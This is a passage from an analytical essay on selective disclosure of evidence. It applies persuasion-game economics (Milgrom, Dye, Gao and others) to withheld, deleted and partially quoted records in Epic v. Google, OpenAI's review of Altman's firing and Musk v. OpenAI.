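The standard economic model of this situation is a persuasion game, in which an informed party with an interest in the outcome chooses which evidence to show a decision-maker. The party can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, introduced the term with the example of a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product. In one version, the buyer can take in only k of them. Milgrom proves that this version has an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the k most favourable pieces and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. In an equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its strategy alone.

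Milgrom calls one observation more favourable than another if it leads to a more favourable belief about quality whatever the buyer thought beforehand. Equivalently, the likelihood ratio of any better product to any worse one must be higher for the more favourable observation. Assuming that evidence can be ranked this way is reasonable for test scores but shakier for email. The message that sounds worst may not best separate guilty companies from innocent ones, because someone who knows that a fault is real may write about it in dull, careful language.

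The section on auctions in Milgrom's paper also applies to documents. Bidders for an oil tract each have their own estimate of its value, and the winner tends to be whoever overestimated it most. Milgrom shows that this problem is worse when the winning bid is low. The winner learns little from the fact that nobody beat a very high bid, but if a low bid wins, all the other bidders must have had low estimates. Similarly, a reader learns little about the rest of an archive if its most shocking document is very shocking, but if that document is mild, the rest must be mild too.

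*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) extends Milgrom's model and tests it in a laboratory. Its set-up is useful for putting numbers on severity. An urn is red or yellow with equal probability, and each ball in it carries a letter. The red urn has 45% As, 25% Bs, 20% Cs and 10% Ds, and the yellow urn has the same percentages in reverse order. A sender, who wants the receiver to believe that the urn is red, sees N balls drawn from it and may show K of them. In a lawsuit, the sender would be the accuser, a red urn a true accusation, and an A the most damaging kind of document.

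If the sender has one ball and shows an A, the likelihood ratio for red over yellow is 4.5. The ratio falls to 1.5 if the A is the best of ten balls, and to 1.005 if it is the best of fifty. A single B slightly favours red, with a ratio of 1.25, but a B shown as the best of ten favours yellow by about 127 to 1, because ten draws from a red urn almost always include an A.

As N grows, senders with a yellow urn can show an A more easily, which makes an A less informative. But a sender who cannot show an A reveals that the urn is probably yellow. Farina and colleagues call these the imitation effect and the revelation effect. They measure the combined effect by the correlation, in equilibrium, between the urn's true colour and the receiver's estimate.

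| | No choice (N = K) | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender shows 1 ball | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Sender shows 3 balls | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.24 |

Three balls picked from ten are more informative than three balls picked from three, even though the sender picks them to persuade. With fifty to choose from, the sender can usually find three As in either urn, so the receiver learns little. Farina and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of balls picked (K), the correlation eventually falls to zero as the number available (N) increases, and that for any fixed N it rises with K. Readers should therefore want more documents from the same archive even when a partisan picks all of them.

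Restricting which items a party may choose to disclose can also make the disclosure more informative. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, show that this happens under certain circumstances when a party can verifiably disclose some but not all of what they know. A judge imposes this kind of restriction by letting a litigant quote one message from a particular week rather than from ten years of email.

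### When selection helps the reader

With the urns, an accuser who has enough balls can always show an A, the worst possible draw. If severity has no ceiling, the result can be different. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) compares a reader who sees one random observation, equal to the truth plus some noise, with a reader who sees the highest of k such observations. A researcher might give a new treatment to the healthiest patient in a group of k instead of to a random one. The reader knows k and allows for it.

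Whether the reader learns more from a selected observation or a random one depends on the distribution of the noise. If the noise is normal, the selected observation is better, and its advantage grows with k, the number of draws it was selected from. The highest of 100 draws with a standard deviation of 1 is much larger than a typical draw, but it is also more predictable, with a standard deviation of about 0.43. A reader who knows k can therefore subtract the expected exaggeration and get a more precise estimate. As k approaches infinity, the selected observation reveals the truth, though Di Tillio and colleagues note that this happens extremely slowly. If the noise is exponential, which makes extreme values more common, the highest of 100 draws is less predictable than a single draw, and selection harms the reader.

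Their formula for the likelihood ratio of the highest of k observations multiplies two parts. The first is the face-value ratio for that observation. The second accounts for the k − 1 observations the reader does not see. It is the chance that a single unseen observation would be lower if the claim is true, divided by the same chance if the claim is false, all raised to the power k − 1. Suppose an accuser publishes the worst of a company's 100 messages, and the severity of the messages follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 if the accusation is false and on 1 if it is true.

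| Severity of the published message | Face-value ratio | Ratio for the worst of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 7 to 1 for the accusation | 70 to 1 against |
| 3.0 | 12 to 1 for | 1.4 to 1 for |
| 3.5 | 20 to 1 for | 11 to 1 for |

A message of severity 2.5 would look damning in a newspaper, but it is too mild to be the worst that a guilty company wrote. At 3.5, it hardly matters that the message was selected. Real documents behave more like the urns if there is a level of severity beyond which readers stop noticing differences, and more like the bell curve if there isn't. If the public treats everything from a rude joke to a written confession as equally a "smoking gun", it will learn little from any large archive.

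These gains require the reader to know k. Di Tillio and colleagues work out a borderline kind of noise for which selection adds a constant, the natural logarithm of k, to the observation. A reader who knows k can subtract the constant and is as well off as with a random observation. But the constant is 2.3 for k = 10 and 4.6 for k = 100, so a reader who does not know k cannot tell how much of a high observation is due to selection. In this borderline case, any uncertainty about k leaves the reader worse off.

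The accuser may gain nothing from searching the archive harder. If readers correctly expect a harder search, they discount the result more. Di Tillio and colleagues describe a "rat race" in which the searcher puts in extra effort and persuades nobody. An accuser in that position would do better to prove how small the search was.

### Trimming an archive until it looks like another

A party with a large dataset can do more than pick out the most extreme items. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) considers a sender who drops some observations from a dataset and shows the reader the rest. The reader sees the amount and proportions of the disclosed data, but not how much data the sender started with. Gao finds that the sender's best strategy is imitation, dropping observations until the remainder looks exactly like a complete dataset from a state of the world more favorable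 to the sender.

Gao gives the example of an algorithm that predicts rain. A good algorithm correctly predicts dry weather in 60% of cases, correctly predicts rain in 20%, wrongly predicts rain in 10% and misses rain in 10%. A bad algorithm correctly predicts dry weather in only 40% of cases and wrongly predicts rain in 30%, while the other two rates are the same. Suppose the owner of a bad algorithm has 1,500 records in these proportions. The owner keeps all 600 correct dry forecasts and throws out 100 correct rain forecasts, 350 false alarms and 50 misses. The remaining 1,000 records are all genuine, but they have exactly the proportions of a good algorithm.

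The owner needed 1.5 times as much data as an honest owner of a good algorithm who shows 1,000 records. That factor is the largest ratio between the probabilities the two distributions give the same outcome, here 60% to 40% for correct dry forecasts. An observer cannot detect the trimming from the 1,000 records alone. Gao concludes that the observer needs some prior idea of how much data the sender should have.

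Imitation therefore works only because the reader is uncertain about the size of the archive. If the reader knows that the owner collected 1,500 records, they can detect the imitation from the 500 missing ones. Gao proves that as this uncertainty shrinks to zero, the reader's conclusions approach those they would draw from the full data.

When the reader doesn't know how many records each owner has, some owners gain at the expense of others. Suppose the reader thinks a good and a bad algorithm equally likely, and believes that owners have at most 3,000 records, with 1,500 the most likely number and the chances declining evenly on either side. By Gao's formulas, an owner who shows more than 2,000 favorable records convinces the reader completely that the algorithm is good, because a bad algorithm would have needed more than 3,000 records to produce them. An owner who shows 1,500 raises the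 reader's belief that the algorithm is good from 50% to 57%, while one who shows fewer than 1,000 lowers it to 31%.

Selective disclosure benefits people with bad algorithms and a lot of data at the expense of honest people with good algorithms and little data, who meet suspicion even when they show everything they have. A reader who expects archives to be bigger is more sceptical of everyone, so no sender benefits from a reputation for having large files. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, find a related problem for senders who commit publicly to one experiment but can run more in private. These senders can't get the full benefit of their commitment if the reader is uncertain enough about how many more experiments they could run and they could gain from hiding some results.

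In the example of damaging messages, Gao's arithmetic also shows that an accuser has to hide far more of the archive than a guilty company does. Suppose an innocent company has 1,000 messages, 20 of them damaging. To make them look like the complete files of a guilty company, in which 10% are damaging, an accuser has to drop 800 harmless messages and publish the other 200. A guilty company with 1,000 messages has 100 damaging ones, and to look innocent it has to drop only 82 of those and release the other 918 messages, 18 of them damaging. The accuser hides 80% of the archive and the company about 8%, so a reader who roughly knows the archive's size would easily catch the accuser but would probably miss what the company did.

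OpenAI published a long series of emails and texts in December 2024, but its length does not show that it is complete. To judge that, a reader would need to know roughly how many relevant messages existed. The same applies to what Musk's lawyers filed.

Imitation is harder when the records are more detailed. Gao shows that recording finer categories of outcome never hurts the reader, and often increases how many times larger a dishonest sender's archive must be than an honest one's. Suppose each message shows its author's rank, and senior managers' damaging messages make up 4% of the archive at a guilty company and 0.2% at an innocent one. To match the ranks too, an accuser needs an innocent archive 20 times as large as the guilty one it imitates, up from five times without them. Readers can reasonably give more weight to releases that keep the names, dates and recipients.

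### Corrections for selective publication

Scientists have a similar problem, because journals prefer striking results and researchers often leave the others unpublished. *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands* (Kasy, 2021) reviews methods that detect and measure this selection using the distribution of p-values, systematic replications and meta-studies. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and many journals treat 0.05 as the threshold for publication.

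Results that just reach statistical significance and results that just miss it should be about equally common in researchers' files. If 500 published results just reach it and 100 just miss it, the misses are being published about a fifth as often, and a statistician can correct for this by counting each one five times. Replications also help because someone repeats a set of studies and reports every outcome. In a meta-study, which pools many studies of one question, larger effects in the small studies than in the large ones are a sign of selection. Gao also cites a 2019 paper by Andrews and Kasy on how to correct estimates for selective reporting.

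All of these methods estimate the disclosure rule from its effects on many results. This works because thousands of studies pass through similar journals and report numbers on a common scale. A document dispute usually involves one party choosing from one archive, perhaps once. Nobody knows how many emails should fall just short of "damning", so we can't look for a gap just below that threshold. We also can't rerun a company's year to see what its staff would write the second time.

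A reader could still estimate q roughly if enough other companies' files were public. After Enron collapsed, American regulators published hundreds of thousands of its employees' emails. But Enron's executives committed fraud, so its archive is a better guide to p. Companies that did nothing wrong seldom have a reason to publish their email.

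## Withheld, deleted and sealed material

Besides selecting favorable documents, a party with embarrassing records can black out a paragraph, let old chat messages expire, refuse to hand over a memo because a lawyer wrote it, or commission a review and publish only a few paragraphs about it. These are all forms of concealment, which means releasing less than one could and leaving a gap that readers can see. Readers can't weigh the missing text, but they can estimate how likely the gap would be if an accusation were true and how likely if it were false, then use those two probabilities in Bayes' rule as they would for a document.

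### Why silence unravels

In 1981 Milgrom and another economist, Sanford Grossman, separately showed that under strict conditions concealment fails completely. Suppose a firm has tested its product and received a score that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It can publish the score or withhold it but cannot fake it, and buyers pay a price equal to the score they expect.

If every firm kept quiet, buyers would expect the average score, 0.5. A firm that scored 0.8 does better by publishing, as does every other firm above 0.5. Buyers then know that a silent firm scored below 0.5, so they expect 0.25 from it. Now the firms between 0.25 and 0.5 gain by publishing, which lowers the estimate for silent firms to 0.125, and so on. The process stops only when buyers assume that a silent firm scored 0, and by then every firm except the worst has published. Economists call this unraveling.

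The argument works only if buyers know that the firm has a score, publishing the score is free, and buyers can check what the firm publishes. Buyers must also be sceptical of firms that keep quiet, and in laboratory experiments people often aren't sceptical enough.

Buyers must also respond to small differences. A buyer who can purchase a little more or a little less rewards every improvement in the score, but Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that firms can stay silent when buyers choose only whether to buy. Suppose buyers purchase if they expect a score of at least 0.4. If every firm stays silent, they expect 0.5 and buy. The firm with 0.9 makes its sale without publishing, so it has no reason to publish, and buyers can't distinguish it from the firm with 0.1, which also makes a sale. Jurors also choose between a few options, so a party that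 expects to win may withhold good evidence.

To interpret silence, readers also need to know which hidden facts would hurt the party withholding them. Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, describe a centrist politician who knows whether the country needs a left-wing or a right-wing leader, when voters think each equally likely. The voter gets a payoff of 1 from the challenger the country needs, 0 from the other challenger and 0.9 from keeping the centrist. If the politician says nothing, the voter makes the safer choice and re-elects the centrist. If the politician reveals the truth, the voter picks the matching challenger. The politician therefore prefers silence either way, and the voter learns nothing from it. The voter could make the politician disclose the truth by always taking silence to mean, say, "left", but Gieczewski and Titova think this interpretation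 implausible, because the politician has the same motive for silence in both cases. A company whose founders have fallen out may be in a similar position if either founder's story would embarrass it.

Publishing usually costs a firm something, such as lawyers' fees or secrets that rivals can read. Suppose the cost is 0.1. Firms that score below 0.2 then keep quiet, because buyers expect an average of 0.1 from silent firms, and a firm with exactly 0.2 ends up with 0.1 whether it publishes or not. If the cost is 0.25, every firm below 0.5 keeps quiet, and silence is much weaker evidence of a terrible score. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full disclosure is still a possible outcome if the cost never exceeds what the information is worth to the firm, though there may be other outcomes in which some firms keep quiet.

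A party can also conceal how old its evidence is. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes people who hold accurate observations of something that keeps changing. Those with fresh observations pay to have the date certified, and those with stale ones don't. If a company cites a safety audit without giving its date, a reader can reasonably guess that the audit is old.

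### When readers don't know whether the evidence exists

A firm that never tested its product usually cannot prove that it has no score. In a 1985 paper, the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed that this lets a firm with a bad score pretend to have none. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that unraveling also fails in several later models when readers are unsure how much evidence a party has and the party cannot prove that it has no more.

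Dye's result is easy to work out for the scores above. Let p be the probability that the firm has a score at all, and suppose it publishes any score above a cut-off x. A fraction 1 − p of all firms are silent because they have no score, and their products are worth 0.5 on average. Another fraction, px, are silent because their score is below x, and theirs are worth x/2 on average. Buyers cannot tell these firms apart, so their estimate for a silent firm is the average over both groups:

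[(1 − p) × ½ + px × x/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + px]

A firm whose score is exactly x must do equally well by publishing, which earns it x, and by keeping quiet, which earns it this average. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

px² + 2(1 − p)x − (1 − p) = 0

The cut-off x is 0.41 if p is 0.5 and 0.24 if p is 0.9. It is also the buyers' estimate for a silent firm.

| Chance that the firm has a score | Cut-off, and buyers' estimate after silence | Chance that a silent firm is hiding a score |
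|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

The more certain a reader is that a party has the evidence, the more its silence counts against it. But even when nine firms in ten have a score, almost a third of the silent firms have none to disclose, so a reader who assumes the worst about every silent firm will often be unfair.

Three years after Dye's paper, Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon showed that when outsiders become surer that a manager has information, the manager will release some bad news they would otherwise have withheld. Readers should therefore watch for anything that shows a document exists. If a witness testifies that a company wrote a memo about a fault, p for that memo rises to nearly 1. Even if the company has already said nothing about the memo for a year, its silence after the testimony counts heavily against it.

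Larger penalties for hiding bad results can lead to less disclosure. *Damages and Materiality*, a 2024 paper, describes a later model of Dye's in which a seller who hid a bad score must pay buyers a multiple of what they overpaid. Raising the multiple reduces disclosure because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a product with no published score, so sellers gain more by keeping quiet. The same paper describes a 2024 model by Schantl and Wagenhofer in which hiding bad news also damages a firm's reputation. That firm publishes its good scores and its very worst ones and hides those in between, so its silence means that the news is bad but probably not catastrophic.

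### Ordinary reasons for silence in a lawsuit

Lawsuits usually concern yes-or-no claims, such as whether managers knew about a fault. Let p now be the probability that the company has a record that would settle the matter. If the managers knew, the record is damning and the company keeps it back. If they did not, the record clears the company, which publishes it unless it has some unrelated reason not to. Let r be the probability of such a reason. The company is certain to be silent if the accusation is true, and silent with probability 1 − p(1 − r) if it is false. The likelihood ratio of silence is therefore

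1 ÷ [1 − p(1 − r)]

Suppose a reader puts the chance that the managers knew at 20% and is 90% sure that the record exists. If innocent companies never had another reason for silence, the likelihood ratio would be 10 and the probability that the managers knew would rise to 71%. If they had another reason half the time, the ratio would be 1.8 and the probability 31%. If they had one nine times in ten, the ratio would be 1.1 and the probability 22%. The main task is to estimate how often innocent companies have another reason (r), which varies a lot from one excuse to another.

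Legal privilege gives an r close to 1, because a company that did nothing wrong will still normally refuse to publish its lawyers' advice. Releasing one privileged document can end the protection of others on the same subject. American courts generally don't let jurors hold a claim of attorney–client privilege against the party that makes it. But since *Baxter v. Palmigiano* in 1976, the Supreme Court has allowed an adverse inference in civil cases against people who refuse to testify for fear of incriminating themselves. A trial court may then permit jurors to assume the missing evidence would have hurt the party who failed to produce it. A claim of privilege is more suspicious when the party has already published the part of the advice that helps it.

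The public can learn little from the fact that a document is sealed or confidential, but more from what the opposing lawyers do with it, since they can read it and are unlikely to ignore an admission that would help them win at trial. Judges also limit how much the parties can hide. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (March 2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused most of the requests to seal papers about Musk's private life, but let him black out one sentence. She also allowed Microsoft to seal parts of an expert's testimony that concerned a family dispute.

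If a judge keeps evidence out of a trial, jurors can't infer anything from a party's silence about it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware both investigated OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and neither objected to it. Musk asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to exclude this, and she largely agreed. OpenAI's witnesses could say that they had negotiated with the attorneys general, but not what the attorneys general had decided. A juror who noticed the omission and concluded that the talks had gone badly would have been wrong.

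Sometimes a party says it does not have the material, which lowers p. When the New York Times asked for messages that OpenAI's employees had sent on X, OpenAI answered that it did not control them, because a California law stops employers from requesting access to employees' social media accounts. According to SDNY Blog, which covers New York's federal courts, the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, still ordered OpenAI to produce some of them. An outsider who had seen a 30% chance that OpenAI could get the messages would have given its silence a ratio of only 1.4.

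Privacy is a good reason to withhold customers' conversations until someone finds a way to hide whose they are. After that, a company needs a stronger reason to keep refusing. The website ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported in *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* that Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce collections of 78 million and 10 million chat logs after a way to remove identifying details was worked out with the plaintiffs.

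Companies also plead commercial secrecy. Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Can't Keep For-Profit Shift Docs From Musk*, described OpenAI's argument that it should not have to hand over planning documents because they could influence future takeover bids by Musk or investments by Microsoft. The magistrate judge rejected the argument, so outsiders learned that it was weak without seeing the documents. When a judge accepts such an argument, outsiders learn only that the law allows the company to withhold the documents, and the company may still have had other reasons to welcome that.

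Cost is a strong excuse for not disclosing evidence when a small firm would have to search ten years of messages, but a poor one when a company already has the relevant memo in a folder.

### Missing witnesses and lost records

The Supreme Court set out the classic American inference from silence in *Graves v. United States* in 1893. If a party alone has it "peculiarly" within its power to produce a witness who could clear up what happened, and does not, jurors may presume that the testimony would have been unfavourable. The requirement that the witness be within the party's power serves the same purpose as p in Dye's model, because a missing witness means little if the party could not have called them.

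Graves benefited from that condition. At his murder trial, the prosecutor drew the jury's attention to his wife's absence from the courtroom. Under the law of the time, a wife could not testify for or against her husband. Because Graves could not have called her even if he were innocent, the Court reversed the conviction.

Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. The duty usually begins when the party can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. For electronic records, American federal courts apply Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in force in its present form since 2015. The rule applies when a party should have kept a record but lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the record cannot be replaced from another source. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order whatever is needed to repair the harm, but no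 more. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party, only after finding that it intended to deprive the other side of the information.

The committee that drafted the rule explained that a careless party may well lose information that would have helped it. Accidental loss is about equally likely whatever the records contain. Suppose 5% of companies lose their messages by accident, and another 15% of guilty companies and 1% of innocent ones destroy them on purpose. An outsider who knows only that the messages are gone should use a likelihood ratio of 20 to 6, or 3.3, in favor of guilt. If a judge then finds that the loss was deliberate, the ratio rises to 15, and if it was accidental, the ratio falls to 1.

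Outsiders don't have to wait for the finding. Courts set a high bar for it because telling jurors to presume that lost messages were damaging can decide a case, and because companies that feared such an instruction would keep everything indefinitely. A newspaper reader's judgment has neither effect, so the reader can use 3.3 until they know more.

### Google's deleted chats

The best-known recent example is *Epic v. Google*. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google in August 2020, accusing it of illegally monopolising the market for Android apps. Google's internal chat system deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless someone in the conversation had turned history on. After the lawsuit began, Google told the employees concerned to preserve relevant chats, but it let them decide which were relevant and left automatic deletion on.

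In March 2023, Judge James Donato found that Google could have saved the chats but chose not to, and that it had falsely assured the court it was taking appropriate steps to preserve evidence. In chats that survived, employees warned one another that anything they wrote with chat history on might come out in a lawsuit. Donato concluded that Google had intended to keep the chats from its opponents, a finding that Rule 37(e) requires for the harshest measures. He ordered Google to pay the legal costs of the dispute over the chats, and waited to see the evidence at trial before deciding what to tell the jury.

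In December 2023, Donato told the jurors that they could, but did not have to, infer that the deleted chats would have been unfavourable to Google. They found for Epic on every claim, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025. Jurors don't explain their decisions, so no one can tell how much the instruction contributed. Two other federal judges, who decided the government's antitrust cases over Google's search and advertising businesses without juries, also criticised how Google had handled its chats. Both found from the surviving evidence, without relying on an adverse inference, that Google had broken the law.

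Outsiders can learn very little from any one deleted chat, because the system deleted chats whatever their subject. A surviving chat in which someone asks to turn the history off before discussing a named subject is much more informative, because that person chose what to hide.

Automatic deletion also affects how outsiders interpret silence. In Dye's model, whether a firm has evidence depends on luck. But a company can choose how long it keeps its messages, and if readers excuse silence whenever the records are gone, companies gain by deleting them quickly. Courts remove this advantage by requiring parties to preserve evidence once they can foresee a lawsuit. That requirement doesn't cover disputes that stay out of court, so a reader should find out when the company adopted its deletion policy and whether it already had reason to expect a dispute.

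### OpenAI's summary of the Altman review

No court had ordered OpenAI to explain the outcome of its best-known internal investigation. On 17 November 2023, its board fired Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications" with the board. Within days he returned as chief executive, and most of the directors who had removed him left. A committee of the new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened.

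On 8 March 2024, OpenAI expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman and published a few paragraphs summarizing the findings. WilmerHale had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that the firing resulted from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, and that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." The reporters O'Brien and Hadero noted that OpenAI did not release the full report.

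OpenAI gave no reason for this in its announcement. Legal privilege is an obvious possibility, since lawyers did the work and employees may have spoken to them in confidence. But a client can waive privilege. In 2017 the directors of the bank Wells Fargo published a report of more than a hundred pages on its sales scandal, based on a review by outside lawyers. Publishing may have been easier for them because much of the blame fell on executives who had already left, whereas OpenAI had just reinstated the person under review.

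Critics took the missing report as a sign that the findings were embarrassing. *An OA update*, an online commentary written before the review ended, had given an 85% chance that the full report would stay unpublished. Anyone who agreed with that estimate should have changed their mind very little when the report was not published. An event that someone thought 85% likely can multiply their probability for any claim by no more than 1 ÷ 0.85, or 1.18. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that WilmerHale had found something damaging could therefore go up to 59% at most.

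The wording of the summary was better evidence than the report's absence. According to OpenAI, the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. The list omits statements to the board, which the board had complained about. OpenAI added that WilmerHale believed the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons. The summary did not give WilmerHale's view on whether the complaint was justified.

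If WilmerHale had found that Altman was candid with the directors, OpenAI would have had good reason to mention it. Suppose it would have done so 85% of the time. The omission is then 1 ÷ 0.15, or 6.7, times as likely if there was no such finding as if there was one. If lawyers are reluctant to judge someone's honesty, so that even a favourable finding would have appeared only half the time, the ratio is 2. Either way, the omission suggests only that WilmerHale did not clear Altman on this point, and the firm may have reached no conclusion.

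The statement that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal is evidence in his favour, because a law firm is unlikely to let a client publish a summary that contradicts its findings. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) reports that Altman apologised that day for not handling a dispute with a former director "with more grace and care," an admission he volunteered against his own interest. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith.

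Two years later, in April 2026, Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation and reported that the review had produced no written report. This is consistent with OpenAI's own account, since OpenAI wrote in its summary that WilmerHale had "briefed" the committee several times. Critics who blamed OpenAI for hiding the report had assumed that one existed, but it seems that none did.

That doesn't entirely answer the critics, because whoever commissions a review can choose whether to ask for a written report. A client may prefer a spoken briefing because it expects bad findings, or because it expects good ones but worries about leaks and lawsuits. OpenAI had reason to worry about both, and Musk had sued it a week before the summary came out.

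Some of the underlying evidence later came out under court order. MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025) covered a July 2025 order to give such documents to Musk. Musk then tried to keep WilmerHale's review out of the trial, arguing in part that OpenAI had disclosed privileged material selectively. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that witnesses could say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had carried out an independent investigation that the company relied on, reasoning that such testimony would require a separate small trial about the investigation itself. OpenAI therefore could not use the review in court without defending it, as it could when it published its summary.

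At the trial in May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, told the jury under oath that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. When lawyers asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). She was also concerned that Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Two former directors testified about Altman's firing and the board's concerns over his honesty (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims*).

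This supports the critics' guess that specific complaints about honesty lay behind the phrase "loss of trust." But Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to hear those complaints, and the former directors had their own decision to defend. Murati's account does not contradict WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns did not cause the firing, because she described what Altman had told her, while the finding was about the directors' motives. The jury did not settle the question, since it decided only that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, and according to KTVU's *Live updates*, the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims.

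In a letter to Altman that month, the House Oversight Committee (2026) also requested a briefing on the OpenAI audit committee that reviews directors' and officers' possible conflicts of interest, along with all documents about it since 2015. The deadline was 22 May. Refusing such a request would count against OpenAI more than publishing only a summary did in 2024, because the request concerns a specific body that almost certainly kept records.

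## Partial quotation and context in Musk v. OpenAI

A party can select evidence by choosing which documents to release from its archive, or which words to show from a released document. A lawyer who quotes half a sentence is doing the second, and readers may not notice the omission because the half can read like a complete sentence. When a company publishes only a summary, anyone can see that material is missing.

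Musk's lawyers chose a few entries from Brockman's journal, then quoted a few lines from each. Cohen reported in *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* that Brockman had kept the journal since 2010 and that it ran to hundreds of pages. Brockman himself put it at about 100 pages, as *OpenAI President Forced to Read Personal Diary in Court* reported. Readers can't check the choice of entries without the whole journal, but they can partly check the choice of lines because OpenAI's post of 16 January 2026 printed longer extracts around some of those lines.

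### The missing half of a sentence

Suppose a manager writes, "I knew the valve leaked, and I had it replaced before we shipped," and the other side's lawyer quotes only the first five words to support the accusation that the firm knowingly shipped a faulty product. If 30% of managers would write the first half when the accusation is true and 10% when it is false, its likelihood ratio is 3. Suppose also that, among managers who wrote the first half, 5% would add the second if the accusation is true, because they were lying or mistaken, and 50% if it is false. The second half then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, and the full sentence has a ratio of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. A reader who initially thinks the accusation is 20% likely to be true would put it at 43% after reading only the quotation and 7% after reading the full sentence.

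A firm can supply the missing half of a quotation much more easily than the rest of an archive, because it has its own copy of the quoted document. Suppose it would publish a helpful second half nine times in ten. Its silence is then evidence for the accusation. The firm would stay quiet about 95% of the time if the accusation is true and 55% of the time if it is false, so a reader who thought the accusation 43% likely to be true should now think it about 57% likely. Readers can therefore trust a quotation more once the other side has had time to complete it and hasn't.

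### The rule of completeness

Under U.S. Federal Rule of Evidence 106, known as the rule of completeness, when one party introduces all or part of a statement, the opponent may require the introduction of any other part, or any other statement, that "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time." The opponent can do this immediately instead of waiting for its own turn to question the witness or present evidence, when jurors might already be used to the shorter version.

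In a 2021 report reprinted by the Colorado Judicial Branch (2025), the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules described Rule 106 as an answer to statements that a party introduces misleadingly. The judge decides how much more the jurors need to hear, and the rule does not entitle a party to read out a whole diary just because the other side quoted a line of it.

Until December 2023 the rule covered only writings and recorded statements, as John Marshall Law School (2023) explained shortly before the change. It also did not address hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts usually exclude hearsay, but they let a party use its opponent's own words against the opponent. Suppose a prosecutor plays a recording in which the defendant says "I owned the gun" and stops the tape before "but I sold it a year earlier." The first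 half is admissible because the prosecutor offers it against the defendant. The second half is hearsay because it is the defendant's own statement in his own favour, and some courts excluded it for that reason, so a party could quote misleadingly and then use the hearsay rule to block the correction.

The amended text, reproduced in DRI's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence Effective December 1, 2023*, lets the opponent complete a statement "over a hearsay objection." The rule now also covers unrecorded spoken words. Antrim notes that a party who wants to add such words still needs admissible evidence that someone said them.

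The amendment matters for a journal like Brockman's. Musk's lawyers could use his words against him, but more of the same entry would be hearsay if OpenAI offered it in its own defence. A hearsay objection no longer keeps out the parts that fairness requires.

Rule 106 governs what jurors hear, so OpenAI could not invoke it against a brief that reporters were quoting three months before the trial. OpenAI published its own extracts, decided for itself how much surrounding text was fair to include, and added commentary, which the rule doesn't provide for.

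### The September call

The first passage comes from notes of a September 2017 call between Musk, Brockman and Sutskever. According to OpenAI's reprint of the filing, Musk's lawyers wrote that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor." In the longer notes, Musk wants to work out how to "transition from non-profit to something" that is both essentially philanthropic and a "B-corp or C-corp or something." A C-corp is an ordinary American company. OpenAI uses "B-corp" to mean a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that commits itself to a public purpose.

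The lawyers supplied the word "remain." In the notes, Musk used the quoted phrase to describe something OpenAI would become. He then told the others that he would not shut down the non-profit, which "should still exist in some form." Sutskever preferred a new entity "beholden to the mission," and Musk agreed that this sounded better.

The fuller notes and Musk's trial testimony both weaken any claim that he was holding out for a pure non-profit in September 2017. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported that the founders had considered a for-profit subsidiary in which Musk would hold a majority interest and appoint four directors to a 12-member board, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would appoint one each. But the notes also help Musk, because they record that he wanted the new entity to be philanthropic in substance and worried about losing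 the "moral high ground." They don't show what he would have accepted from a company he had no part in. "In some form" could describe a non-profit that controls the whole business or a small foundation that sits beside it.

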